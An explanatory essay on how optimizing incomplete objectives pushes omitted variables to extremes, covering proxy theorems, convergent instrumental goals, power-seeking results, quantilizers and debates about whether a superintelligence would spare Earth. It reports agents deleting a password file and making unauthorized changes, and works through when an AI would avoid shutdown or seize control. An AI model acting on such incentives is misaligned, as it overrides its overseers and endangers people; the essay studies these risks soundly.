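An absent variable can be pushed to its limit without harm. Neth gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*, and a budget of *x* + *y* ≤ 5, where neither can be negative. True utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. Maximizing the proxy puts *x* at 0 and *y* at 5, which also maximizes true utility, because a unit of *y* adds twice as much utility as a unit of *x* and uses the same amount of the budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise say that the outcome in Theorem 1 may not be suboptimal, so showing that it is harmful requires a separate argument.

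Another of Neth's examples shows how much the answer can depend on the starting point. True utility is *x* + *y*, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty, and neither can fall below zero. The budget is 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20, so each additional unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of about 6.64. Suppose beauty is too hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. Optimizing the proxy takes beauty to 0 and happiness to about 4.25, so utility is also about 4.25.

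The last steps toward that corner are very bad trades. Lowering beauty from 1 to 0 raises happiness by only 0.08. People who started with 2 of each, for a utility of 4, still end up slightly better off, but people who started with 3 of each, for a utility of 6, lose nearly a third of it. This second group gains at first, because the unspent part of the budget allows happiness to rise to 3.58 with beauty still at 3. That brings utility to 6.58, close to the best possible. A robot that held every omitted attribute constant would stop there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose this as another remedy, but acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot do this for a large and unknown set of attributes.

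Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a general condition for harm, which Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states that are allowed by *C* and have at least that much utility is closed and bounded, ignoring the attributes' minimum values. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to states that *C* rules out or that fall below the chosen level. By their Theorem 2, this condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy would push true utility down to any given level, provided the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

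Neth first objects to that proviso. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness, yet optimizing happiness doesn't harm people who start with 2 of each, because beauty can't fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −1, optimizing happiness would lower their utility from 4 to about 3.3. The theorem describes what would happen if the minimums were low enough, but doesn't establish how low they are. In this respect Compactness is too weak to explain why proxies fail.

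Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Every feasible state reaches any utility level below that bound, and the feasible states extend downward forever when *C* is the only limit. Neth shows that this has little to do with proxies by passing the utility *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve that squeezes it between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, so optimizing happiness still takes people who began with 3 of each to a state they consider worse, but Compactness no longer holds. This seems to me the more serious objection, because a condition for harm shouldn't depend on whether we choose a utility scale with a lower bound.

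Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state that is best by the true measure, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Optimizing the proxy puts all the omitted features at their minimums, so under this condition it misses the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started.

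Happiness and beauty satisfy Minimal Balance from either starting point, because the best state has 3.32 units of beauty. Actual Balance holds only for people who start with 3 units of each. Without any beauty, their utility can be at most 4.25, which is less than the 6 they start with but more than the 4 of people who start with 2 units of each. Neth also defines two measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the difference in utility between the best possible outcome and the proxy's outcome, here about 2.4. It is the most utility anyone should give up to learn the true utility function and optimize that instead. Actual proxy loss is the difference between the status quo and the proxy's outcome, which is 1.75 for the first group and −0.25 for the second.

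Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. By Theorem 1, the omitted features reach their minimums, and under Actual Balance one of those minimums is worse than what people have now, so harm follows immediately. The logic is valid, but whether the condition holds depends on facts about particular variables. A dry river may well be worse than the status quo at any level of output, but this is much harder to believe about the ugliest possible paint. Both conditions also rely on Theorem 1 to bring the omitted features to their minimums, and therefore on a budget that every omitted feature draws on.

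Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that harm can occur without a shared budget. They consider it unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. In their own model, an agent optimizes a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. A humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function will rearrange the world to increase its reward, which is likely to be catastrophic. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does about as badly as the second robot unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

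The argument depends on nearly all outcomes being close to worthless, so an outcome picked for unrelated reasons is almost certain to be bad. It therefore resembles redrawing free variables at random more than draining a river. The model also doesn't favor the status quo when outcomes tie, because it breaks ties using a fixed list of possibilities.

### Naming every attribute

If leaving attributes out of the objective causes the trouble, an obvious remedy is to include them all. Cross and colleagues study an agent whose training guarantees that it values every attribute people value and always prefers more of each. They call its objective a "tradeoff proxy" because the agent can differ from people only in how much of one attribute it will give up for another.

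Such an agent always ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where increasing one attribute requires reducing another or leaving the feasible set. This gives some protection by ruling out pure waste. But Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible set is bounded, every point on the frontier is the unique best state for some tradeoff proxy. The worst such proxy therefore leads the agent to the frontier point people like least.

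In an example from Cross and colleagues, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed ingredients budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It has accurate data on both. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but leave money for fewer meals. One end of the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, and some tradeoff proxy ranks that point first, even though the proxy always rewards more satisfaction. This is not quite the worst outcome, since the restaurant could also serve fewer meals that satisfied nobody. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst state only if some state on the frontier has no feasible state below it in every respect, and Cross and colleagues don't consider feasible sets with that shape very natural.

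A variable can be in the objective and still be pushed to its limit. If the objective gives *z* a weight *v*, the direct term in Osborne's formula is *v* instead of zero, and the pressure on *z* becomes *v* − λ ∂*g*/∂*z*, where λ is the shadow price. Including *z* in the objective therefore protects it only if *v* is at least as large as the value of the budget that each unit of *z* uses.

How large the weight has to be depends on the shape of the budget. As with the railway switches, Cross and colleagues prove only that bad proxies exist, and in some settings the weights would have to be very wrong to produce one. With Neth's curved budget, a proxy that counts beauty at half its true weight still ends with 2.74 units of beauty and 97% of the best possible utility. Beauty disappears only if its weight is 1/19 or less. With the factory's straight-line budget, a small change in the weight can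 have a much larger effect. If the program maximizes *x* + 0.9*w*, the pressure on the water is still −0.1, and the river runs dry. With a weight of 1.1, the pressure is +0.1, so the program leaves all 10 units of water in the river and makes nothing.

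## Absent variables that are resources, obstacles or by-products

In the factory program, the constraint *x* + *w* ≤ 10 explicitly links output to water. An agent that acts in the world usually has no such list of constraints, but the links still exist, because whatever it does to raise its score uses, moves or disturbs other things.

Suppose an AI drives a car, and its only instruction is to get a passenger to the airport as fast as possible. The instruction leaves out fuel, people on crossings, the passenger's nausea and the radio station. Fuel is a resource. Air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, so overcoming it at twice the speed takes about four times as much energy over the same distance, and the AI will burn the extra fuel if that gets the car there sooner. People on crossings are obstacles, because waiting for them takes time. Nausea is a by-product, because the hard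 braking and fast cornering that save seconds make people sick. The radio station is left arbitrary, because it doesn't affect how long the trip takes.

Not all of the linked variables end up at an extreme. More of a resource often remains useful, so an agent may take all there is. An obstacle only has to be out of the way, so the car gains nothing by making a pedestrian move farther once they are out of its path. A by-product ends up wherever the best plan leaves it. The passenger will probably feel more nauseous than on a normal trip, but the car has no reason to make the nausea as bad as possible, and the ride would be comfortable if the smoothest route were also the fastest.

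These gaps rarely show in ordinary driving. A car that learned from human drivers was trained only on trips where the driver also wanted everyone to arrive safely, so the omitted variables either varied with travel time or barely varied. Trouble is more likely when the car finds a way to save time that no human driver would have used.

### Regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model of the resource link. They wanted to formalize a claim by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued that AI systems of almost any design would have reasons to protect themselves and gather resources. Some critics had replied that a powerful AI with no interest in people would simply leave them alone. The model tests that reply as follows:

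1. The universe consists of separate regions, each in some state.
2. At each time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. It can always do nothing.
3. A region's next state depends only on its present state and on the action there. The action may use up resources, return them or yield new ones, which go into a common pool.
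4. When the agent stops, every region's final state earns a score, and the agent's total is the sum of these. The agent follows a plan with the highest possible total.

The agent is indifferent to a region if all of its states earn the same score. The state of such a region is an absent variable, linked to the objective only through the common pool of resources. A resource can be anything that gives the agent more choices, including energy, matter and technology.

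Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region in which every step returns the resources it used and at least one step yields something extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Strictly, the panels fit the definition only if a single time step is long enough to include that return.

Their first theorem applies when the agent is indifferent to a region. If some best plan leaves enough resources idle for a "cheap lunch" there, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. Another best plan may leave the region untouched, in which case the choice between them depends on how the agent breaks ties.

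The second theorem gives the condition under which the agent must take resources from the region. Let *u* be the highest score it can get from the other regions without any resources from this one. If a cheap lunch in the region would make possible a plan that scores more than *u* elsewhere, every best plan takes resources from the region. This is because a plan that takes nothing scores at most *u* elsewhere, and the region adds the same amount to the score whatever state it is in, so the plan that uses the cheap lunch scores higher. In other words, the resources have a positive shadow price.

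A third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region's state. If the region's best and worst states differ by Δ in score, the agent still takes resources whenever doing so lets it score more than *u* + Δ elsewhere.

So the agent has a positive reason to leave a region alone if taking resources there would use up more than it brings in, or if the damage would lower the agent's score by more than the resources would raise it elsewhere. The theorems don't settle whether people on Earth could rely on the first condition, which depends on how much the agent would use up and how much it would gain.

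The second theorem is also weaker than the word "strip" suggests, since "takes resources" could mean felling one tree, clearing a continent or even buying timber. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade with people as long as trade brought in more resources than force, but they expect force to bring in more once the agent is much stronger than humanity as a whole.

Their example, the Bit Universe, shows what determines the amount. Each region is a row of bits, which can be 0, 1 or X (disordered). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose there are two regions of four bits. People live in one, which starts as 1111. The other has a weight of 1. The agent starts without energy.

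| Other region at the start | Weight on the human region | Best score if the agent leaves the human region alone | Best score overall | Human region under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 2 | 4 | all four bits burned |
| 0111 | 0 | 3 | 4 | at least one bit burned, the rest either way |
| 1111 | 0 | 4 | 4 | anything from no bits burned to all four |
| 0000 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4 | all four bits burned |
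| 0000 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | untouched |

In the first row, the agent could fill only half of the other region by burning that region's own bits, so it burns the human region instead. In the second row, it needs only one unit of energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an indifferent agent burns all the human region's bits, or all but one, if the number of bits outside the human region that start as 0 is at least the number of bits in a region. This condition ensures that the agent has enough use for the energy.

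They conclude that "whatever A's values are, it does not leave region h alone", where A is the agent and *h* the human region. The last row is a narrow exception, because the human region already happens to be in the state the agent scores highest. If people had arranged their bits as 0101 because they liked the pattern, the same agent would burn the two 0s.

The model lets regions affect each other only through the common pool, so smoke from one cannot drift into the next. The agent also knows the result of every action, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a less capable one might never find the plans their theorems describe. A commenter on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, an informal guide to the paper, objected to its calling instrumental convergence "proven". Instrumental convergence is the general claim that agents with very different goals will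 seek the same means. The commenter pointed out that a toy model cannot prove a claim about the world, but expected instrumental convergence to hold in many other toy models and to matter in reality.

### How much control a modest target justifies

An agent with a small goal needs few resources, so it might seem to have few links to the rest of the world. But the AI that only has to make 15 widgets, and loses the square of any error, also has a reason to control whatever could disturb production. Let *v* be the number of widgets it makes and *m* the average, E[*v*]. The error splits into two parts:

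*v* − 15 = (*v* − *m*) + (*m* − 15)

Squaring this and taking the average gives

E[(*v* − 15)²] = E[(*v* − *m*)²] + 2(*m* − 15) E[*v* − *m*] + (*m* − 15)².

The first term on the right is the variance. The middle term is zero, because *v* − *m* averages to zero. The AI's expected score is therefore

−E[(*v* − 15)²] = −Var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − 15)².

Once the average is 15, the AI can improve further only by reducing the variance. Power cuts, supplier strikes and people who might switch the AI off all matter because they can affect the variance, unlike the paint on the bins.

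The incentive exists but shrinks quickly. Suppose the count typically varies by about 2 widgets, for a variance of 4. Halving that variation with a spare machine lowers the variance to 1 and raises the score by 3. Halving it again adds 0.75, and everything the AI could do after that, including taking control of the world, adds at most 0.25 in total. An AI that maximizes widgets has no such limit on how much it can raise its score.

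Rare disasters can account for much of the expected loss, because squaring magnifies large shortfalls. If the variance is 1 but there is also a 1% chance that somebody shuts the AI down before it makes anything, the expected loss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 225, or 3.24. The risk of a shutdown accounts for more than two thirds of this. Suppose the AI could try to seize control, and that success would remove all the loss while failure would leave it with no widgets. The attempt would reduce the expected loss only if the chance of failure were below 3.24 ÷ 225, or about 1.4%.

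The AI could also make the 15 widgets early and lock them in a safe, where a shutdown would no longer affect the count. If that brought the expected loss down to 0.01, seizing control would improve the expected score only if the chance of failure were below about 1 in 22,500. So for most agents, a modest target doesn't justify taking over the world. It could for an agent so capable that success is almost certain, because this objective has no penalty for effort or disruption, and any improvement, however small, raises the score. If any count from 10 to 20 were acceptable, the incentive would be weaker, but the AI would still gain by reducing the chance of a count outside that range.

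### Links that protect

Some links give the agent a reason to preserve a variable. The factory whose ore arrived by barge kept enough water in the river for the barges to float. People could have similar protection if an AI depended on them for repairs, electricity or trade. Such protection lasts only until the agent finds a better substitute. If the factory built a railway for its ore, it would drain the river.

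*AGI is likely to be cautious* quotes Russell's sentence about extreme values and calls it probably untrue of the real world, because an agent would push variables to extremes only if it knew its environment perfectly. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might hesitate to turn the solar system into them, because undiscovered physics could make the plan a poor one, or distant rivals could notice the power output and destroy the AI. The post predicts that many intelligent agents would avoid irreversible steps, gather knowledge first and make paperclips only from resources they were certain they could spare.

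Even a slight chance of a useful discovery can justify a delay. Suppose draining a marsh would earn the factory 10 units now or 9 units in a year. During that year, the program might discover something in the marsh that is worth 50 units to production and that draining would destroy. If the chance of this is *q*, waiting earns 9(1 − *q*) + 50*q* on average, which is more than 10 when *q* is above about 2.4%. The discovery has to be useful to production, so a rare frog that only people care about would not count. If the program finds nothing useful during the year, it drains the marsh.

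The post's author makes a similar concession, doubting that caution makes human survival any more likely, since an AI could store everyone's DNA and then regard killing them as reversible. One commenter pointed out that investigating the universe also takes resources, such as a telescope larger than any people have built, and that the AI would want to be sure nobody could shut it down in the meantime. The same commenter added that a strong enough AI could take control of Earth without killing anyone and decide later whether to keep people alive. Another warned that a reckless AI would defeat the cautious ones, and a third that a curious AI might experiment on people.

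The most basic objection was that the post never addressed Russell's claim, which the commenter described as a straightforward one from optimization theory. Gathering information might itself push variables to extremes. The author called this fair and assumed that the claim holds in classical optimization, despite not finding it in the textbook *Convex Optimization*. But the author replied that the real world is different because an agent there cannot move freely between states. An Earth that had fallen into a black hole could not be recovered, so an agent should learn as much as it can from a model before it tries anything drastic.

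That concession was unnecessary, because the paint on the bins is already a counterexample in classical optimization. The argument from unreachable states is also weaker than it looks, because ruling out some states shrinks the feasible set, but the best remaining state can still be at a limit. For example, if the factory can drain the river only over ten years, the river still ends up dry.

### What power-seeking theorems establish

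Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems are among the formal results about whether AI agents would seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that these results don't support the conclusion people draw from them, that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad finds the first two theorems plausible but unsurprising, and compares an agent indifferent to people with a coffee drinker who cares little for the welfare of the beans. The third theorem covers agents that do care about people, but it implies only that they will sometimes move resources from one region to another, as most governments do. Catastrophe would also require the agent to put a low weight on the human region, and Thorstad sees no argument that it would. Designers choose the weights and could make that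 one large. They could also have the agent multiply each act's score by its estimate of the probability that people would judge the act non-catastrophic.

Both remedies put people back into the objective, so neither conflicts with the second theorem, which is about agents whose objective leaves people out. The disagreement is over how hard this is to do correctly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think human preferences are too complicated for an agent's own values to match by chance. The 0101 pattern shows how a large weight on the wrong feature can fail. Thorstad replies, correctly, that nothing in their theorems supports this view of human preferences. The theorems therefore cannot settle how likely an objective is to leave people out.

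Thorstad also examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that bears on whether a system stays switched on, another variable that most objectives omit. According to the theorem, most ways of reassigning rewards among states favor moves that keep more states within reach. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so most reward assignments favor avoiding it. Thorstad's counterexample replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. Because Dreamland has so many states, most reward assignments now favor entering it. Either the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, or designers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

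The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. The agent's goals are random, in the sense that no outcome is more likely than any other to be one it values. Tarsney then proves results of different strengths:

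- If one option offers every lottery that another offers and some more besides, a random agent is more likely to choose it. This is not certain, because the extra lotteries may be of no use to the agent, which leaves a tie.
- If the option extends the range in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it, and would accept some risk to get it.

Real choices usually close off some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney proves that options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give an agent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the others prefers the first option, because it can avoid that outcome for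 certain. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives that outcome a probability of a half instead of a third. Neither option can be said to offer more power without some information about the agent's goals.

Tarsney concludes that the results are most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is attractive under nearly any goal. They are much less predictive in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful have rivals and seeking power has drawbacks. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. For example, if everyone in a group of friends would defer to anyone who suggested a pizza topping, each of them has complete power over the pizza. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, or that aligning them will be hard.

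### Side effects in ordinary work

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents change things nobody asked them to change. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorized. A program replayed everything the model did and checked separately whether it had finished the task and whether it had changed anything else. One task was to cancel a single meeting in a series, and the failure was cancelling the whole series.

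The models finished the task in 89.2% of the 2,211 runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2%. Among the successful runs, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails matched the description. The models were told to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of these runs. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

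The rate also varied with how the records were arranged. It was 9.4% when the item stood alone, 22.1% when it belonged to a series or thread, and 21.0% when related records existed in another tool. Tan and colleagues treat this as an association, not as proof of a cause. Three people who checked a sample of the changes agreed with the program on 72 of the 78 for which they reached a clear majority.

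These links between records differ from a link to the objective. When a model replies to a customer about an outage and also comments on the internal ticket, the comment does not improve the reply. Like the paint, the comment does not affect success at the task, and habits from training or a misreading of the request may determine whether it appears. Models that were about equally successful also differed widely in how often they made unauthorized changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both finished about 88% of tasks, but GPT-5.4 made such changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

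Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that the software around a model can matter even more. They ran about 7,500 trials of programming agents on harmless requests. One request was to tidy a folder containing junk and an old-looking file with the only copy of a company's passwords. Deleting the junk was enough to succeed, but three of the four agents also deleted the passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside a program that stops to ask before continuing, and in up to 27.7% inside more permissive programs. With Claude Code, removing a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch also raised the rate from zero to 17.1%.

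Neither study checks whether a particular change helped the agent succeed. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) checked this in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* for 7,660 successful solutions from 18 models, many of them to the same programming tasks. They undid each edit separately and reran the task's tests. On the larger of their two sets of tasks, an average of 11% of an agent's code edits were unnecessary for passing the tests. Of the unnecessary edits they examined further, 89% still changed how the program behaved, for instance by hiding an error that it used to report.

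By this measure, human programmers left slightly more unnecessary code than the agents did, about 14%. But tests miss some of what good code has to do. When Goel and colleagues added checks for behavior the tests didn't cover, the comparison reversed, and the agents' share of necessary code was 4.5 percentage points below the programmers'.

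## How strong the link must be to matter

For an exact optimizer, any link is strong enough to matter. Suppose the factory now gets its water from a well, and the river matters only because high water slows the delivery trucks a little. Each unit of water in the river reduces the maximum output by a thousandth of a unit, so the constraint is *x* + 0.001*w* ≤ 10. With 6 units in the river, the factory can make at most 9.994. Draining the river through a sluice raises that to 10, so the program drains it to gain 0.006 units.

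Real optimizers rarely behave like this. Changing things takes effort, and most processes don't find the last thousandth of a unit.

### Costs of change

Suppose that lowering the river by one unit uses up *c* units of output. The program then gains 0.001 − *c* on each unit it drains. If *c* is below 0.001, it empties the river, and if *c* is above 0.001, it leaves all 6 units in place. It never stops partway because the net gain or loss is the same for every unit.

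The result changes if there is a penalty that grows with the size of the change. If lowering the river by *d* units carries a penalty of 0.001*d*², the penalty rises at a rate of 0.002*d* per unit, which reaches the gain of 0.001 per unit when *d* is 0.5. The program therefore lowers the river from 6 to 5.5 and stops. With the original link of 1, the same penalty would be too small to keep the program from draining the river completely.

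Whether a link is strong enough to matter also depends on how far ahead the program plans. If digging the sluice reduces output by 1 unit once, and a dry river adds 0.006 units every day, the gain makes up for the loss in 167 days. A program that plans for the next decade therefore drains the river, while one that plans only for the coming month leaves it alone. Better tools reduce the output lost to digging, so this kind of protection tends to weaken over time.

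A downside to draining the river protects the river only if the objective reflects it. Draining kills fish, for example, but the program's objective doesn't include dead fish. Designers can deliberately add a penalty for change, such as the one that keeps a trained language model near its starting model. The environment can also make change counterproductive. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent, for instance, leaves a region alone when extracting its resources would use up more than it brought in.

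### Limited optimizing power

The Boltzmann optimizer is an example of a process that makes better plans more likely without always choosing the best one. It multiplies each plan's starting probability by *e*<sup>*k* × score</sup>, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose the river starts out equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 10, and the factory always makes as much as the river allows, so *x* = 10 − 0.001*w*. The 10 is the same for every plan and cancels, leaving a weight of *e*<sup>−0.001*kw*</sup>, which falls as the river rises. If *a* = 0.001*k*, the average river level is 1/*a* − 10/(*e*<sup>10*a*</sup> − 1).

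| Optimizing power *k* | *k* × link × range | How much likelier an empty river is than a full one | Average *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 times | 4.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 times | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,000 times | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 10<sup>43</sup> times | 0.1 |

The second column gives a rule of thumb. The strength of the link times the river's range is the most that the river can change the score, here 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. Multiplying this by *k* gives the exponent by which an empty river is favored over a full one. The pressure is hard to see when this exponent is below about 1, and it determines how full the river ends up when the exponent is well above 1.

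An optimizer with a *k* of 10 is already fairly strong. If output were also free to start anywhere from 0 up to its limit, this optimizer would bring it to about 9.9 on average, within 1% of the best possible, and the river would still average 4.9. Going from a *k* of 100 to a *k* of 10,000 would then raise output by only about 0.1%, from 9.986 to 9.9998, but the river would fall from 4.2 to 0.1, because the optimizer uses the weak links to get the last small gains in performance. Somebody who had watched the factory run well for years with a healthy river would have little reason to expect this drop.

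How much the river's level initially varies also matters. Suppose the level follows a bell curve around 6, with a standard deviation of 1. The average then falls by *k* × link × variance, which is 1 unit at a *k* of 1,000, so the river drops to 5 rather than the 1.0 in the table. At a *k* of 10,000 it is still nearly dry, at about 0.2. For a variable that seldom strays far from its usual value, the rule of thumb should therefore use its typical spread, not its whole possible range.

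### Capping the pressure with quantilizers

If weak links bite only at high optimizing power, a designer could cap the power. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative is the quantilizer, which works in three steps:

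1. Start with a distribution of plans considered reasonably safe, such as the plans that human managers would come up with.
2. Rank these plans by score and keep only the top fraction *q*.
3. Draw one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to its original probability.

Since the plans that remain had a total probability of *q*, each becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before. If human managers would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* at 1% causes it at most one time in 10,000. This limit holds whatever the objective leaves out, so nobody has to list the absent variables. Cross and colleagues say their results favor designs such as quantilizers over relying on training alone.

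Suppose the managers' plans are spread evenly over all feasible combinations of output and river level. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% by output leaves the river at 4.99 on average, since nearly all of the ranking comes from output. Picking from the top 0.1% leaves the river at 4.2, and picking from the top 0.01% leaves it at about 1.5.

The cap is weaker when only the river separates the plans. If every manager already gets as much output as the river allows, the top 10% of plans are those that leave less than 1 unit of water, with an average of 0.5. A quantilizer selects a plan by its rank, regardless of its margin, so a link of a billionth would do as much damage here as a link of 1.

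Risks also add up over repeated decisions. A one-in-10,000 risk, taken independently a thousand times, has a nearly 10% chance of occurring at least once. The guarantee is also only as good as the starting distribution, which is hard to supply for tasks no human has done.

### A small weight on the river

A designer could instead give the river a small weight *v* in the objective. As in the original factory, this saves the river only if the weight is larger than the link, which was 1 there and is 0.001 here. A weaker link therefore requires a smaller weight, even when the optimizer is exact. With limited optimizing power, the rule of thumb applies to the difference between weight and link. A weight of 0.002 raises the average river level to 5.8 at a *k* of 100 and to 9.0 at a *k* of 1,000.

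Whether a weight is too small to matter can depend on the optimizer's resources. Suppose an agent has total resources *B* and would have to give up a fraction *f* of them to spare something. If the agent values resources in proportion to their amount, it loses *fB* in value by sparing the thing, so the weight it places on the thing has to exceed *fB*. If its resources grow a million times larger, the weight must too. Such an agent can spare a river when it has few resources and drain it when it has many, without any change in what it values. But if the agent's value grows with the logarithm of its resources, so that each doubling is worth the same, it loses about *f* by sparing the thing, however many resources it has.

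### Would a superintelligence leave Earth its sunlight?

A long-running dispute about AI concerns a link far weaker than a thousandth. Some optimists say that superintelligent machines would leave people alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay on MIRI's website. An AI with a use for unlimited energy could surround the Sun with collectors, forming a Dyson shell. Earth has a radius of 6,400 kilometers and is 150 million kilometers from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's light. The AI would give up that fraction of its energy if it left a hole in the shell for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.

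The essay rejects only the inference from a large solar system to a safe Earth, as an addendum makes clear. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky says the outcome depends almost entirely on that condition and very little on the $170 billion. The rejection follows from the factory example, because sunlight is a shared budget, the AI can use all of it, and an exact optimizer that gives Earth no weight takes Earth's share too.

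Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, had already questioned the "no weight" condition a year earlier, in response to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post about an AI truly indifferent to people. Soares pointed out that such an AI could harvest energy from both the Sun and Earth's living things, so long as each source yielded more energy than harvesting it took. Christiano replied that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference about human survival, for or against, would outweigh the gain. Soares answered that the post was only about an AI with no such preference.

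The two sides therefore agree about what an exact optimizer does when the weight is zero, but disagree about the weight and, to a lesser extent, the size of the trade-off.

#### What sparing people would cost

How much the AI gives up depends on what it spares. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. That is about 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> of the Sun's output and about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food the usual way takes far more power.

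Christiano doubts that enclosing the Sun is the main danger. An AI economy growing at full speed would probably wreck Earth's climate long before then, so sparing people would mainly mean delaying that growth. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs should therefore give up well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. Preserving Earth's environment as well would mean giving up more, but probably still less than a billionth. An AI with a very slight preference for sparing people might therefore boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

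These estimates assume a patient AI whose position is secure from rivals, and the link is weak only under those conditions. An AI that discounted the future at 1% a month would count a month's delay as a loss of about 1%, which is ten million times a billionth. Competition also makes delay matter more. If several AIs are racing to claim resources, a few days' delay makes little difference to the total, but a slower AI could lose much of its share. Christiano considers such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

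Soares gave another reason why an AI might give up a lot by sparing humans: people who built one superintelligence could build a second, and killing them may be easier than guarding against that. Carl Shulman, who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's reply, answered that several AI guards for every human would use few resources compared with feeding the humans. That is plausible for an AI with secure control of the planet, but a weaker one still fighting for control can't assume that guarding humans would take so little.

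#### What else the AI could do with the light

Some optimists hope that people could pay for the sunlight by trading. They cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours of labor to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and a less productive country needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, the first gets the same food for 25 hours of labor and the second for 45.

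But that argument only compares trading with not trading, and the AI could also take the sunlight. For trade to be the better option, people would have to turn their sunlight into something the AI values more than whatever it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could, and points out that horses went to glue factories once cars had replaced them, because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay. In the factory example, the river has to add more to output than its water would elsewhere, as it did when the barges needed it.

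Christiano and Greenblatt suggest that an AI might have reason to keep humans alive because of trade with parties other than humans. It might someday meet aliens who care about humans and would offer something in exchange for humanity's survival. It might also cooperate with distant civilizations it never meets, on the theory that they reason as it does and would cooperate in return. Soares accepts that an AI might sell copies of human minds to aliens, but finds the broader arguments about distant cooperation unconvincing. Greenblatt acknowledges that those arguments work only if the AI cares about such considerations, which isn't obvious.

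#### Whether the AI would optimize that hard

The sunlight argument also requires an optimizer sensitive to a change of half a billionth in the energy it collects, which is roughly the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. If we score plans by the fraction of the Sun's output they capture, the rule of thumb puts the threshold at a *k* of about 2.2 billion. A less precise optimizer would accidentally waste far more light than Earth receives.

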